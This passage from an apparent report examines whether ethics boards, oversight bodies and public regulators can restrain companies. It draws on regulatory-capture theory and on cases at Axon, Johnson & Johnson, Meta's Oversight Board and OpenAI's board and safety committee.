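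An adaptable remit can help, depending on who has the power to change it. A company can leave the committee's charter as it is while expanding into activities the charter doesn't cover. When Meta adds features to Facebook or Instagram, for example, it can decide whether its Oversight Board may review what people post there, and the board has no power over WhatsApp unless Meta grants it. To keep up with such changes, a committee would need the right to extend its own remit.

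Irrevocable funding comes closest to holding a company to its promises, because Meta cannot take back what it has paid into the Oversight Board's trust, whatever happens to the charter. But with two exceptions, the trust deed obliges nobody to add more, and the bylaws leave future amounts to Meta. A company could solve this by endowing its board at the start. Schuett and colleagues put the Oversight Board's budget at $20 million a year, which a $500 million endowment would cover if it earned 4 percent a year after inflation.

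Such permanence also makes a bad committee hard for the company to correct, because the company cannot cut its funding or rewrite its rules. Schuett and colleagues accept that a powerful committee would itself need oversight, and suggest a central organisation that supervises several committees.

Meta has not given its Oversight Board an endowment. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Carozza, the board's co-chair, announced that new money would keep it running through 2028. Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*, reported that the exact amount was undisclosed. If Meta pays nothing after 2028 and no other funder appears, the board could run out of money even if its charter stays the same.

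## The case for public regulators, and the case that industry takes them over

Supporters of public regulation argue that only a body with legal force can resist commercial pressure for long. A company cannot cut off a public regulator's funding as it can its own ethics committee's. A regulator can fine a company, keep its product off the market, and demand records that a committee could only request. Because it also has power over every competitor, a careful company is less likely to lose business to less careful ones.

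### Why a rule for everyone makes caution cheaper

Suppose two companies are about to release rival AI models, and each expects to earn $500 million (all figures here are invented). A safety test would cost $50 million and delay the release by some months. A company that tests while its rival doesn't would lose $200 million in sales to it. An accident with either model would frighten customers away from both companies, so each untested model on the market reduces each company's expected profit by $50 million.

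| Company's profit, $ million | Rival tests | Rival skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 450 | 200 |
| Company skips the test | 650 | 400 |

A company earns $200 million more by skipping the test, whatever its rival does. So both skip it and earn $400 million each, although each would earn $450 million if both tested. An ethics committee that forced one company to test would halve that company's profit and leave the other company's model untested. A mutual promise to test would be fragile, because each company could gain $200 million by breaking it.

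A law can make both companies test, provided the expected penalty for skipping is more than $200 million. If inspectors catch only half the offenders, the fine has to exceed $400 million. A regulator with too few investigators may therefore fail even if the law is well written.

The law leaves each company $50 million better off. A company may therefore ask for regulation, and profit from it, without having captured anyone.

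Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, reach a related result with a mathematical model. In the model, a regulator sets a minimum safety standard, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist firm adapts it for a particular use. Suitable standards for both firms commit each to doing its share, making the product safer and more capable than it would be without regulation. But a weak standard that binds only the specialist can backfire, presumably because the developer leaves the safety work to the specialist. These results follow from the model's assumptions, not from data on real companies.

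A rule binds only the companies within its jurisdiction, so a company in a country without the rule can skip the required test and take customers from companies that must comply. Governments with the rule may then drop it to help their own companies keep up. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country can make itself secure by removing safeguards and winning the AI race. Abiri argues that such a race endangers everyone in it and that the answer is stronger regulation.

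### Stigler's theory

The case for regulators assumes that they will use their power for the public. The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that they usually don't. No company can lawfully force its rivals to close or its customers to pay more, but the state can do both, so industries have good reason to seek its help. Stigler concluded that an industry generally acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Scholars now closely associate him with the idea of "regulatory capture", though he never used the phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

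Stigler expected a politically strong industry to choose control over new competitors rather than cash subsidies. His example was the US quota on imported oil, which he said cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. A $2.5 billion subsidy would have been worth as much to the industry as the quota, but existing refiners would have had to share it with every newcomer.

A hypothetical rule shows why voters put up with this. It is worth $1 billion to five firms and costs 250 million people $5 each, so the public loses $250 million more than the firms gain. Each firm gains $200 million on average and could sensibly spend $20 million lobbying for the rule. For a citizen, an evening spent studying the rule is worth more than the $5 at stake, and one letter to a legislator will hardly affect the result.

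A $10 million campaign against the rule would cost only 4 cents a person. But people would benefit from its success whether or not they contributed, so most would let others pay. Economists call this the free-rider problem. The five firms have a milder version of it, because they can easily see who hasn't paid, and any one of them gains enough to fund the whole lobbying effort alone. Stigler took the idea that small groups of producers organise more easily from the economist Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021).

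Elections don't solve this, because voters choose a representative, not a position on each rule. A legislator who turns down ten industries makes ten determined enemies. If each request resembled the one above, the refusals would save every voter $50, but few voters would hear about it. Stigler thought voters would have rejected the oil quotas in a direct and informed vote.

Local ballots in November 2026 came close to such a vote. In ten US states, 40 of 41 local measures on data centres went against the industry, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). This is consistent with Stigler's theory, since a data centre affects each of its neighbours by much more than $5.

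Stigler's evidence was uneven. He studied the weight limits that US states placed on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where railways specialised in long hauls that trucks could not yet match, and where the roads were better. The first two patterns suggest that interest groups shaped the limits, but the third would also appear if states only wanted to protect their roads. The rules in Texas and Louisiana are stronger evidence of interest-group influence. They allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

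He also examined when states began to license eleven occupations, expecting larger and more urban occupations to obtain licences earlier. More than half of his estimates were not statistically significant, and he conceded that the results were "not robust". A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses.

The economist Sam Peltzman later defended a less absolute version of this argument, in which a rule can do good on balance and still favour large firms (Conversable Economist, 2022). The FDA, for example, requires proof that a drug is safe and effective, which an established manufacturer can provide much more easily than a small one. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which Congress passed to make banks safer, also drove many small banks out of business.

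### Bootleggers and Baptists

A legislator who votes to enrich five firms still needs a respectable reason to give voters. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains where that reason can come from. Yandle had joined a federal council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, hoping to teach the regulators some economics, but many of them already knew quite a bit. He was more surprised that people from the regulated industries sometimes feared he would succeed in removing costly rules.

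Yandle's title refers to American laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their lawful competitors have to close. The campaigners make the law respectable, and the bootleggers, like any organised group with money, can help politicians get elected. Yandle says regulators are content too, because a simple rule that applies to everyone is easy to enforce.

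Such an alliance can support a good rule as well as a bad one. Sunday closing may reduce drunkenness even if bootleggers profit from it. In the safety-test example, both companies earn more under the law, and anyone who campaigned for it on safety grounds was right. The companies' support would be more suspicious if they had added a requirement that kept out newcomers without making anyone safer, such as a $100 million licence fee.

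Yandle thought these alliances could end, because new technology or a change in prices can turn a protective rule into a burden for the firms that once wanted it. His example was AT&T, whose telephone monopoly came with limits on what else it could sell. The monopoly became worth less to the company once microwave and satellite links created better opportunities elsewhere.

### Which way AI companies would push

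The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, applies both theories to AI. It casts safety campaigners as the Baptists, most of them sincere, and large AI developers as the bootleggers. Five or six companies have taken turns at the technical frontier, with about ten more close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by roughly 80 percent since 2023. Developers facing that much competition might welcome rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves. For example, spending $20 million a year to comply with a safety law would take 0.2 percent of revenue at a company that takes in $10 billion, but half at one that takes in $40 million.

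Thomas Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, also argues for caution because he thinks AI safety has enormous potential for capture. Both he and R Street argue that companies have the motive and opportunity to capture regulators, but neither shows that a particular company has done so.

Stigler also argued that politics gives small firms more influence than they would have in an unregulated market, so the largest firms may not always win. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8 percent. Legislators can similarly exempt small AI developers from a safety law.

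R Street would rather leave AI governance to private bodies, including insurers and voluntary standard-setters. It expects them to compete for users' trust, as credit-rating agencies do. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) uses the rating agencies as a warning. Banks paid the agencies that rated their bonds, which gave the agencies a reason to give high ratings.

Yew and Judge worry that companies will use safety work to avoid regulation rather than to obtain it. A company might train a model on synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) partly because privacy laws may not cover them. It can also use safety work to influence future laws. Companies describe their tests for dangerous abilities as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain level. When legislators propose binding rules, the same companies call the science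 of testing "nascent". In 2024, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that the early state of this science was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early" when discussing SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill.

Yew and Judge do not claim that the tests are useless, and an immature science can be a good reason to wait. They show that the argument for waiting is convenient for AI companies, but not that the companies make it for that reason. Their example of open-source software is also inconclusive. Google asked the European Union to exclude such software from its AI Act, and the final law exempts much of it, but the exemption might have passed without Google's request.

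Large developers would welcome costly rules if R Street is right, but resist them if Yew and Judge are. The two accounts also differ on what would happen afterwards.

| What to check | If large developers use rules against rivals | If large developers try to escape rules |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a costly rule that binds every developer | Support it | Oppose it or propose a voluntary version |
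| Exemptions | Oppose them for small firms | Seek them for their own products |
| Money for enforcement | Enough to police newcomers | As little as possible |
| After the rule takes effect | Small firms leave the market | Large firms carry on much as before |

The industry's opposition to SB 1047 seems to fit both Yew and Judge's view and R Street's theory. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, notes that the bill required only basic documentation and review, and only from the largest companies for a narrow class of advanced models. Large parts of the technology industry still fought it. R Street's theory also predicts that the largest companies would oppose the bill, because a law aimed at them gives them little advantage over small ones. A bill that imposed the same fixed cost on every developer would be a better test of the two theories.

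Election spending, like SB 1047, suggests that state AI rules may not protect dominant companies. Leading the Future, a network of political groups, wants a single federal AI law to override state laws, and argues that regulation entrenches dominant companies. Gage reports that one of its largest donations, $25 million, came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman. If state rules would protect OpenAI from competition, its president has little financial reason to fight them. He may have other reasons, though, and large developers could still shape a federal law to suit themselves.

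Amodei's position is harder to classify, because he objected to parts of SB 1047 but now supports mandatory outside testing. R Street could see this support as an incumbent raising its rivals' costs. But a company in the safety-test example would also want mandatory testing if it were willing to be careful but could not afford to be careful alone. The details of the law would help to distinguish these two motives, especially what it requires of small developers and whether those requirements reduce any danger.

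Companies that opposed a rule can also come to support it once it is in force. Carpenter and Moss discuss the economist W. Kip Viscusi's argument about US limits on cotton dust in textile mills. Once the large mills had bought the equipment they needed to comply, they stopped asking for changes to the limits. Viscusi inferred that they now valued the rule because a newcomer would have to pay the same costs. If AI companies behave like this, they will fight a safety law before it passes and defend it a few years later.

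### The reply that capture is often unproven

Carpenter and Moss want more evidence before they accept Viscusi's inference. The mills' silence might reflect broad public support for the limits, or the difficulty of changing any American law. Carpenter and Moss trace this kind of reasoning to Stigler, who held that researchers should infer a law's purpose from its effects. Every regulation moves money from some people to others, so a researcher who looks for winners will always find them. The economist Roger Noll warned that this reasoning risks tautology.

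A case from 1927 shows how the method can go wrong. The new Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasting, and later scholars commonly attributed this to existing stations that wanted to keep out competitors. Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that Moss and Jonathan Decker found essentially no evidence of this in the historical record. Every major interest group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, had supported the decision because it kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts.

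A regulator can also favour industry for reasons other than capture. In the same book, Nolan McCarty argues that when an industry is very complex, even a regulator devoted to the public must rely on companies for information, and its decisions will tend to suit them. The public may still be better off than if the government banned the activity or ignored it. Christopher Carrigan examined the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The industry influenced the agency, but so did voters and elected legislators, who had given it aims that may have been incompatible.

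Moss and Carpenter also use a formula to separate weak capture, which leaves a rule worth keeping, from strong capture, which does not. They describe the value of a captured rule as

B − K − C

where B is the benefit of the rule, K its cost and C the loss that capture causes. Suppose a safety rule prevents $3 billion of harm a year and costs $1 billion to follow. If companies weaken it enough to lose $500 million of the benefit, it is still worth $1.5 billion. Abolishing it makes sense only if capture costs more than $2 billion, or somewhat less if the government expects every rule to clear a minimum net benefit. The rule that enriched five firms, by contrast, left the country $250 million worse off and deserves abolition. Stigler explained how a rule like that can pass, but it takes a count of actual rules to show how common they are.

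Finally, Moss and Carpenter dispute that the public is always too scattered to win. In 1980, after national reporting on contamination at Love Canal in New York State, Congress passed the Superfund law on cleaning up toxic waste over the chemical industry's vehement objections. The political scientist Gunnar Trumbull goes further. He argues from case studies that consumers and other large groups organise more often than Olson's reasoning suggests, and that politicians listen because such groups have a legitimacy that companies lack.

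Some agencies also resist industry better than others. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar compared three US public health agencies, including the FDA, with the bureau that regulates gun dealers. He found the health agencies considerably more independent, and attributed this partly to their own scientific expertise. Four agencies are too few to separate the effect of expertise from that of gun politics, but the contrast is evidence against the view that industry always takes over its regulator.

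## What companies did when advisory ethics boards objected

Few advisory boards have publicly told a company not to build something it wanted to build. The best-documented clash was at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras. Google and its AI lab DeepMind also set up ethics boards in the 2010s, but these offer much less evidence of what happens when a board objects.

### DeepMind and Google

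Google bought DeepMind, a London company, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's founders had asked for an ethics board as part of the deal, and Google agreed. Neither company ever published a list of the board's members or an account of its decisions, so outsiders don't know whether it made any. In 2019 the journalist Hal Hodson reported in *1843*, a magazine from The Economist, that a legal agreement would give the board control of any human-level AI that DeepMind built. If so, the board had binding power over a technology that did not yet exist.

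DeepMind was more open about a second body, a panel of unpaid outsiders it appointed in 2016 to review its work with British hospitals. The panel published reports in 2017 and 2018. Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal in April 2019 that members had disagreed with the company over how much information they could see, whether their recommendations should be binding, and how independent DeepMind was of Google. DeepMind had announced in November 2018 that the team behind its hospital app would move to Google, and the panel had closed as part of that move before Olson's article appeared. A company can thus remove a critical adviser by reorganising, without having to reject its advice.

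DeepMind's leaders also spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Olson reported in May 2021 that Google had ended those talks, and that a board mostly of Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work. Google was evidently unwilling to give up that much control, but this is weak evidence of how it treated advice.

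Google's advisory council provides even less evidence of how companies respond to objections, because Google dissolved it in 2019 before it could give any advice. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one of its eight members, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her statements on transgender people and immigration. Another member resigned within days. The episode is better evidence of employees' influence, since their petition helped close the council.

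### Axon drops face recognition

Axon founded its AI ethics board in 2018 to advise on new policing technology, "not to formally approve particular products", according to the board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). Most of the civil rights advocates Axon invited declined, some because members had to sign confidentiality agreements. Axon picked the first members, and the board then suggested others. By 2019 the board had eleven members, including computer scientists, lawyers and people who had worked in law enforcement.

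Axon's ethics board was well supported for a body without a veto. Axon promised to involve it at the earliest stage of a new product, and members said they had received all the information they asked for. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University School of Law, prepared the board's meetings. Axon's employees could take ethical concerns to a designated board member instead of their managers.

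Axon's ethics board spent much of its first year on face recognition. It concluded that the technology was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. It said Axon should at least wait until the technology was far more accurate and worked equally well across races, genders and other groups. It asked Axon to commit not to develop products that identify people by matching their faces against a database. Axon agreed on June 27, 2019, the day the board's findings came out, according to the Policing Project's *Responding to call from ethics board, leading producer of police body cameras* (2019).

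Following this advice probably required little change from Axon at the time. The company had told the board that no staff were working on putting face matching into a product, though it was doing research and watching the market. Axon's founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, also left open the possibility of selling such products later. In a statement quoted in Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech*, he promised not to sell them for body cameras "at this time".

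Axon might have held back on face recognition even without the board. The Associated Press attributes the pause at Axon and larger technology companies partly to a backlash from civil liberties advocates and a wider debate about racial injustice. Motorola Solutions, Axon's closest competitor, says it has also chosen not to use face recognition on body cameras to proactively identify people.

Axon also withdrew a new software tool for collecting data from social media after the board objected to it. Following this advice may have cost Axon more, though the company has not said what the tool might have earned. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) lists the withdrawal among the board's successes but notes that Axon had rejected its advice on other occasions.

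### The vote on armed drones

In 2021 Axon told its advisory ethics board about ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot and fire remotely. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed et al., 2023) describes what followed. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had chaired the board, wrote the account with eight other former members and the Policing Project.

The board spent more than a year on the proposal. Some members thought that uses such as crowd control at protests were beyond discussion, so the board considered only the case it found most persuasive, a small pilot in which police would use the drone where they might otherwise shoot someone. It designed strict safeguards for the pilot:

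- The drone could never carry a lethal weapon or decide for itself to fire.
- An officer could fire only after a supervisor confirmed that doing so complied with the rules.
- Legislators would have to authorise the programme.
- The public would be able to see video of each use.
- Axon would disable the drones of any police force that misused them.

In May 2022, according to the Policing Project's *Report on Axon's Project ION*, Axon's ethics board voted 8–4 against the Taser drone pilot, even assuming Axon adopted every safeguard. The four members in favour pointed out that US police had shot and killed more than 1,000 people in the previous year. An ordinary Taser reaches only 25 feet, which often makes it useless against someone with a weapon. They thought a few cities should be allowed to try the drone.

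The majority took the possible benefit seriously but doubted that police forces would follow the rules. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies that vary widely in quality, and officers fired by one often find work at another. In Florida, agencies employed nearly 1,100 previously fired officers in an average year. Members also worried that competitors would copy the drone without the safeguards.

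Research on ordinary Tasers did not settle the argument. In a Chicago study, police used force 10 percent more often after they received Tasers and did not use their guns less, but they used force less often after Axon changed its training materials. Given this evidence, a company could reasonably side with the minority.

Later that month, a gunman killed 21 children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2, less than three weeks after the board's vote, Smith announced that Axon would develop Taser drones to stop mass shootings. Executives described drones hidden in school ceilings, which a remote operator would fly towards a gunman using a network of cameras. The board had never evaluated drones in schools, and it had warned Axon for years against constant surveillance.

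Smith's 2019 book, *The End of Killing*, had already included a scene in which a Taser drone stops a shooting at a daycare centre, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*. Axon told the board about the announcement shortly before making it. "I begged Rick not to go public with the weaponized drone plan," Friedman told The Markup.

### Resignation as a form of pressure

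On June 6, 2022, nine of the board's twelve members resigned. They had always accepted that Axon could reject their advice, but they thought it had broken its promise to consult them before doing so. Axon paused the project the same day. Smith said the announcement was meant to "initiate a conversation on this as a potential solution", according to the Associated Press' *Company halts plans for Taser drone* (2022).

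The resignations seem to have influenced Axon more than the vote did. By the sceptics' reasoning, a company can ignore a private vote with almost no consequences, whereas nine public resignations damage its reputation at once. But other people had also criticised the plan to put weapons in school ceilings, and Axon had little to lose by pausing. It had no drone to sell, and had said only that it would have a working proof of concept by the following year.

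The nine members who resigned from Axon's ethics board could explain their decision publicly, partly because Axon had already announced the drone. Their confidentiality agreements covered unannounced products. Axon had also agreed that the board could publish a report on its vote. Without that consent or an announcement, members who resigned could not have described the product they objected to.

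Members who resign also stop learning what the company plans next, and the company decides who replaces them. In September 2022 Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which it says is independent and advises on "a limited number of products per year". The Markup found a year later that an Axon executive vice president led the council and that Axon's website had no public reports from it. The old board's reports also appeared to be gone from the site.

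The resignations delayed the armed drone but did not end Axon's interest in it. By January 2023 Smith was trying to win over teachers and policymakers. In July Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. When a charitable foundation that held Axon shares proposed ending the project, Axon replied that police could probably have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57 percent of the fatal shootings it had analysed. Axon did not share the analysis when The Markup asked for it. In September 2023 a spokesperson said the concept was still at an early stage and that interest was highest where it might save the lives of officers and the public, which suggests that schools were no longer the main market.

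Threatening to resign might have worked better than resigning, because members whose threat succeeds can keep their seats. But the threat has to come before the company commits itself publicly, and Axon gave its board very little time. The threat is also weaker if the company doubts that members will carry it out. Paid advisers who value their access have some reason to stay, and three of Axon's twelve did not join the resignation.

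### Face recognition returns

In December 2025, six and a half years after Axon ruled out face recognition, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing it on Axon's cameras with up to 50 officers. The system looked for about 7,000 people, including 6,341 whom police had flagged for risks such as violence or escape and 724 wanted for serious crimes. Officers received no alerts during their shifts. Specially trained colleagues reviewed possible matches later, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025).

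Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, called the trial early field research and "not a launch". He wrote that the technology had become significantly more accurate and that Axon was proceeding with insights from its new advisory council. On this view, Axon followed the old board's advice as long as the reasons for it held. The board had left open whether better technology could ever justify face recognition on body cameras.

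But the board had asked for equal performance across groups as well as greater accuracy. Axon told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and angle affect all such systems and "can disproportionately impact accuracy for darker-skinned individuals". That casts doubt on whether the technology met the condition of equal performance. The board had planned to return to the question once Axon met both conditions, but by 2025 the board no longer existed. Friedman, by then an outside critic, wanted Axon to publish its evaluations and objected to a trial without public debate or rigorous scientific testing.

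Public overseers did not hold up the trial either. Edmonton's police commission reviewed the plan in September 2025 and had no objections. The police sent a privacy assessment to Alberta's privacy commissioner on December 2, the day they announced the trial, and started the trial the next day. When the commissioner's office said the police lacked approval, they replied that the regulations required them only to submit the assessment, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. The commissioner was still reviewing the project in April 2026, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026).

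Little has emerged about how well the cameras worked. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reports that a "critical fault" prevented them from matching faces for a week and that the police asked to extend the trial into January. The chair of the police commission said that the police would report on the trial before taking further action. The R Street Institute's *How Sheriffs Can Get Body Camera AI Right* (2026), published that November, describes the trial but gives no results. Axon may still be keeping the letter of Smith's 2019 promise, which was about selling the technology. When Axon (2026) announced its next body camera in October, it did not list face recognition among the features.

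### Advice that Johnson & Johnson followed

Seriously ill patients sometimes ask a drug company for "compassionate use" of a medicine that regulators have not yet approved. In 2015 Janssen, the pharmaceutical arm of Johnson & Johnson, began sending such requests to an outside committee of doctors, ethicists and patient representatives, run by the medical ethicist Arthur Caplan at New York University. Janssen kept the final decision but followed the committee's advice.

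The committee started with daratumumab, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. Janssen had a limited supply, so a dose for one patient could mean one fewer for another. During the 2015 pilot, the committee considered dozens of requests, each for a single patient.

Very little money depended on the committee's answers, since Janssen gave up only some doses if the committee said yes and nothing if it said no. The profit came from selling the drug after regulators approved it, and the committee had no say in those sales. Daratumumab, sold as Darzalex, brought Johnson & Johnson more than $11 billion in sales in 2024.

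Johnson & Johnson also had something to gain from outside advice. In 2014 a small drug company called Chimerix had refused an unapproved medicine to Josh Hardy, a seven-year-old boy with a life-threatening infection, and faced a national campaign until it found a way to provide it. A company that has to refuse a dying patient can defend itself better if independent experts have judged the request by published principles. The committee may well have made these decisions fairer, but its record does not show that Johnson & Johnson would follow advice to give up a profitable drug.

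### Ethics staff inside technology companies

Employees probably raise most of the ethical objections in a technology company, long before any outside board hears about the product. Two interview studies describe what happens to those objections.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They found three main obstacles. Companies organise their work around launching products, so a concern that might delay a launch gets little priority. Managers reward what they can measure, and ethical improvements are hard to quantify. Companies also reorganise their teams often, which breaks up the relationships that ethics staff rely on to learn about and influence products. As a result, raising a concern depended heavily on individuals willing to take a personal risk, which was greater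 for people from marginalised groups.

For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics in industry. These employees had little authority over products and had to persuade the teams that did. They were most successful when they presented an ethical problem as a legal risk or a product defect. The study's title refers to the narrow ethics that results. At Axon, for instance, an employee could have argued that a Taser drone was inaccurate in high wind, since engineers can fix that fault. The objection that nobody should put armed drones in schools can't be presented as a defect, and it isn't a compliance issue until a law forbids the practice.

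Neither study can show how often companies overrule their ethics staff, because both rely on participants' accounts of their own experience. Frustrated employees may also have been more willing to talk, or more afraid to. Still, the two studies broadly agree with each other and fit the outside boards' experience. Ethics staff have the most influence when their advice also serves a goal the company already has.

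### What the cases share

Companies mostly followed advice that cost them little money or was useful to them. Axon gave up face recognition when it had no such product in development, and Johnson & Johnson took advice on requests that involved hardly any revenue. Axon's withdrawal of its social media tool is the most likely exception, but the tool's value is unknown. None of these boards is known to have made a company abandon a large and reasonably certain profit, but none is known to have faced a case that clearly tested whether it could, since even the armed drone was years from earning anything.

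The boards also had the most influence early in a product's development. Axon's board explained in 2019 that it could suggest design changes before they became too expensive, and could sometimes dissuade the company from starting a project. By the time Smith had promised the public a drone, the board could no longer change his mind in private, and the members who objected most strongly left.

These cases probably overrepresent the boards' failures, because resignations get more news coverage than bad ideas that managers quietly drop. Axon's confidentiality agreements made this imbalance worse. Board members could discuss a product once Axon had made it public, but they had to keep what they knew confidential if Axon never brought the technology to production. They might therefore have been unable to mention the board's most complete successes.

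Publicity can favour the companies too. Smith still cites the 2019 decision as proof that Axon is willing to say no. Companies have no reason to announce the advice they ignored, so if board members object, are overruled and stay on, outsiders will usually hear nothing about it. The publicised cases show that a company can override its advisers and that public resignations can make it pause, but not how often either happens.

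## Whether boards with binding powers have used them: Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic

Axon was free to ignore its ethics board. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each given an overseer some binding power, so their records are a better test of whether legal power makes a difference. Outsiders know much more about what these overseers may do than about what they have done, because only Meta's publishes its decisions.

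### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust that also owns a company employing the board's director and staff, according to the Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed*. The trustees include Stephen Neal, a lawyer who also sits on the board of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Kate O'Regan, a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court. Meta cannot dismiss an Oversight Board member over an unwelcome ruling.

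Meta must obey the Oversight Board's rulings on posts but only has to reply to its recommendations. Yoshino and Lemos report that the board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations by July 2026. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted roughly 75 percent of the recommendations in whole or in part.

Meta seems to have obeyed its Oversight Board's rulings. *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*, by Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, says that Meta has kept its promise to uphold them. The writers co-chair the board, so they have an interest in saying this, but the rulings are public, and the people who posted the disputed content would notice if Meta ignored one.

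Complying with the rulings costs Meta very little, though. Some of them concerned breast cancer posts that Meta had removed because its software could not distinguish nudity in health information from other nudity. Restoring such a post matters to the person who wrote it but has no visible effect on Meta's revenue.

Recommendations can reach further, because one rule change affects billions of users. Aswad and colleagues credit the board with a protocol for handling crises such as wars and contested elections, and with notices that tell users which rule they broke. Since early 2025, users who commit a first minor violation can also avoid a strike on their account by completing an educational exercise. These changes cost money, but they probably also spare Meta some angry users and bad press.

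The 75 percent figure can't show whether Meta ever accepts an expensive recommendation, because it weights all recommendations equally and includes those Meta adopted only in part. Out of 300 recommendations, Meta would have rejected about 75, and those could easily be the ones that threatened the most revenue. It would be more useful to grade each recommendation by its cost to Meta and have someone other than the board check whether Meta did what it had agreed to do.

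The board has the least power over Meta's largest decisions. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme, in which outside organisations assessed viral claims, and replace it with Community Notes, which users write. The board had no vote on this, because it can bind Meta only on the posts it reviews. That April it criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and for not saying whether it had studied their effect on human rights. Meta went ahead anyway, and by March 2026 the board was warning about the risks of introducing Community Notes outside the US.

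The board could also only complain about Meta's handling of elections. In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) criticised Meta for removing an Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, before the midterm elections. It also criticised restrictions on the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was standing for re-election. The co-chairs did not know why Meta had left No Kings out of cross-check, a programme that gives important accounts a human review before Meta acts against them. The board had by then made more than 32 recommendations about cross-check. After failures in Brazil's 2022 election, it had also asked Meta to publish figures on how well its election safeguards work, but Meta had still not done so four years after that election.

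Meta's Oversight Board is not known to have stopped the company from doing anything lucrative. Its binding power does not cover the decisions that could have that effect.

### OpenAI's directors dismiss Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board has made the boldest known use of binding power at an AI company. On November 17, 2023, it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors, later testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Employees revolted, and investors pressed for Altman's return. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

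According to an independent review, the directors acted because trust between them and Altman had broken down, not because they were worried about safety, so they do not seem to have been trying to stop a product. The episode is still a warning to any overseer that relies on legal rights. The board's opponents did not have to defeat it in court, because the company could not run without its staff.

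The OpenAI board's defeat in 2023 does not mean that a safety committee would lose an argument over a single release, because dismissing a chief executive can threaten every employee's job and shares, while asking for two more weeks of tests threatens neither. But a committee that blocked the company's main product for a year would probably need support from much of the staff.

### A committee that can halt a release

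OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee, a group of its directors, in May 2024. In an update for a summit in Paris the following February, OpenAI (2025) said the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. This power then came only from the board, which could presumably have revoked it.

Removing the power became harder in October 2025, when OpenAI wanted the attorneys general of California and Delaware to let it restructure. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out what OpenAI agreed to, besides putting its mission ahead of shareholders' interests on safety:

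- The committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company, and its chair may not sit on the company's own board.
- The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The company must supply the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board decides if the two disagree.

Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, thought the deal gave the committee a "pretty active role", according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Neither side can end the agreement alone, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute. But the nonprofit can apparently change the committee's authority if it gives California's attorney general advance notice. The agreement does not clearly require the attorney general's consent.

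The nonprofit appoints every director of the company, but this safeguard is weakened because the two boards have almost the same members. The attorneys general wanted at least two directors to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI now has exactly two such directors out of 11. They are Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Christiano also sits on the committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

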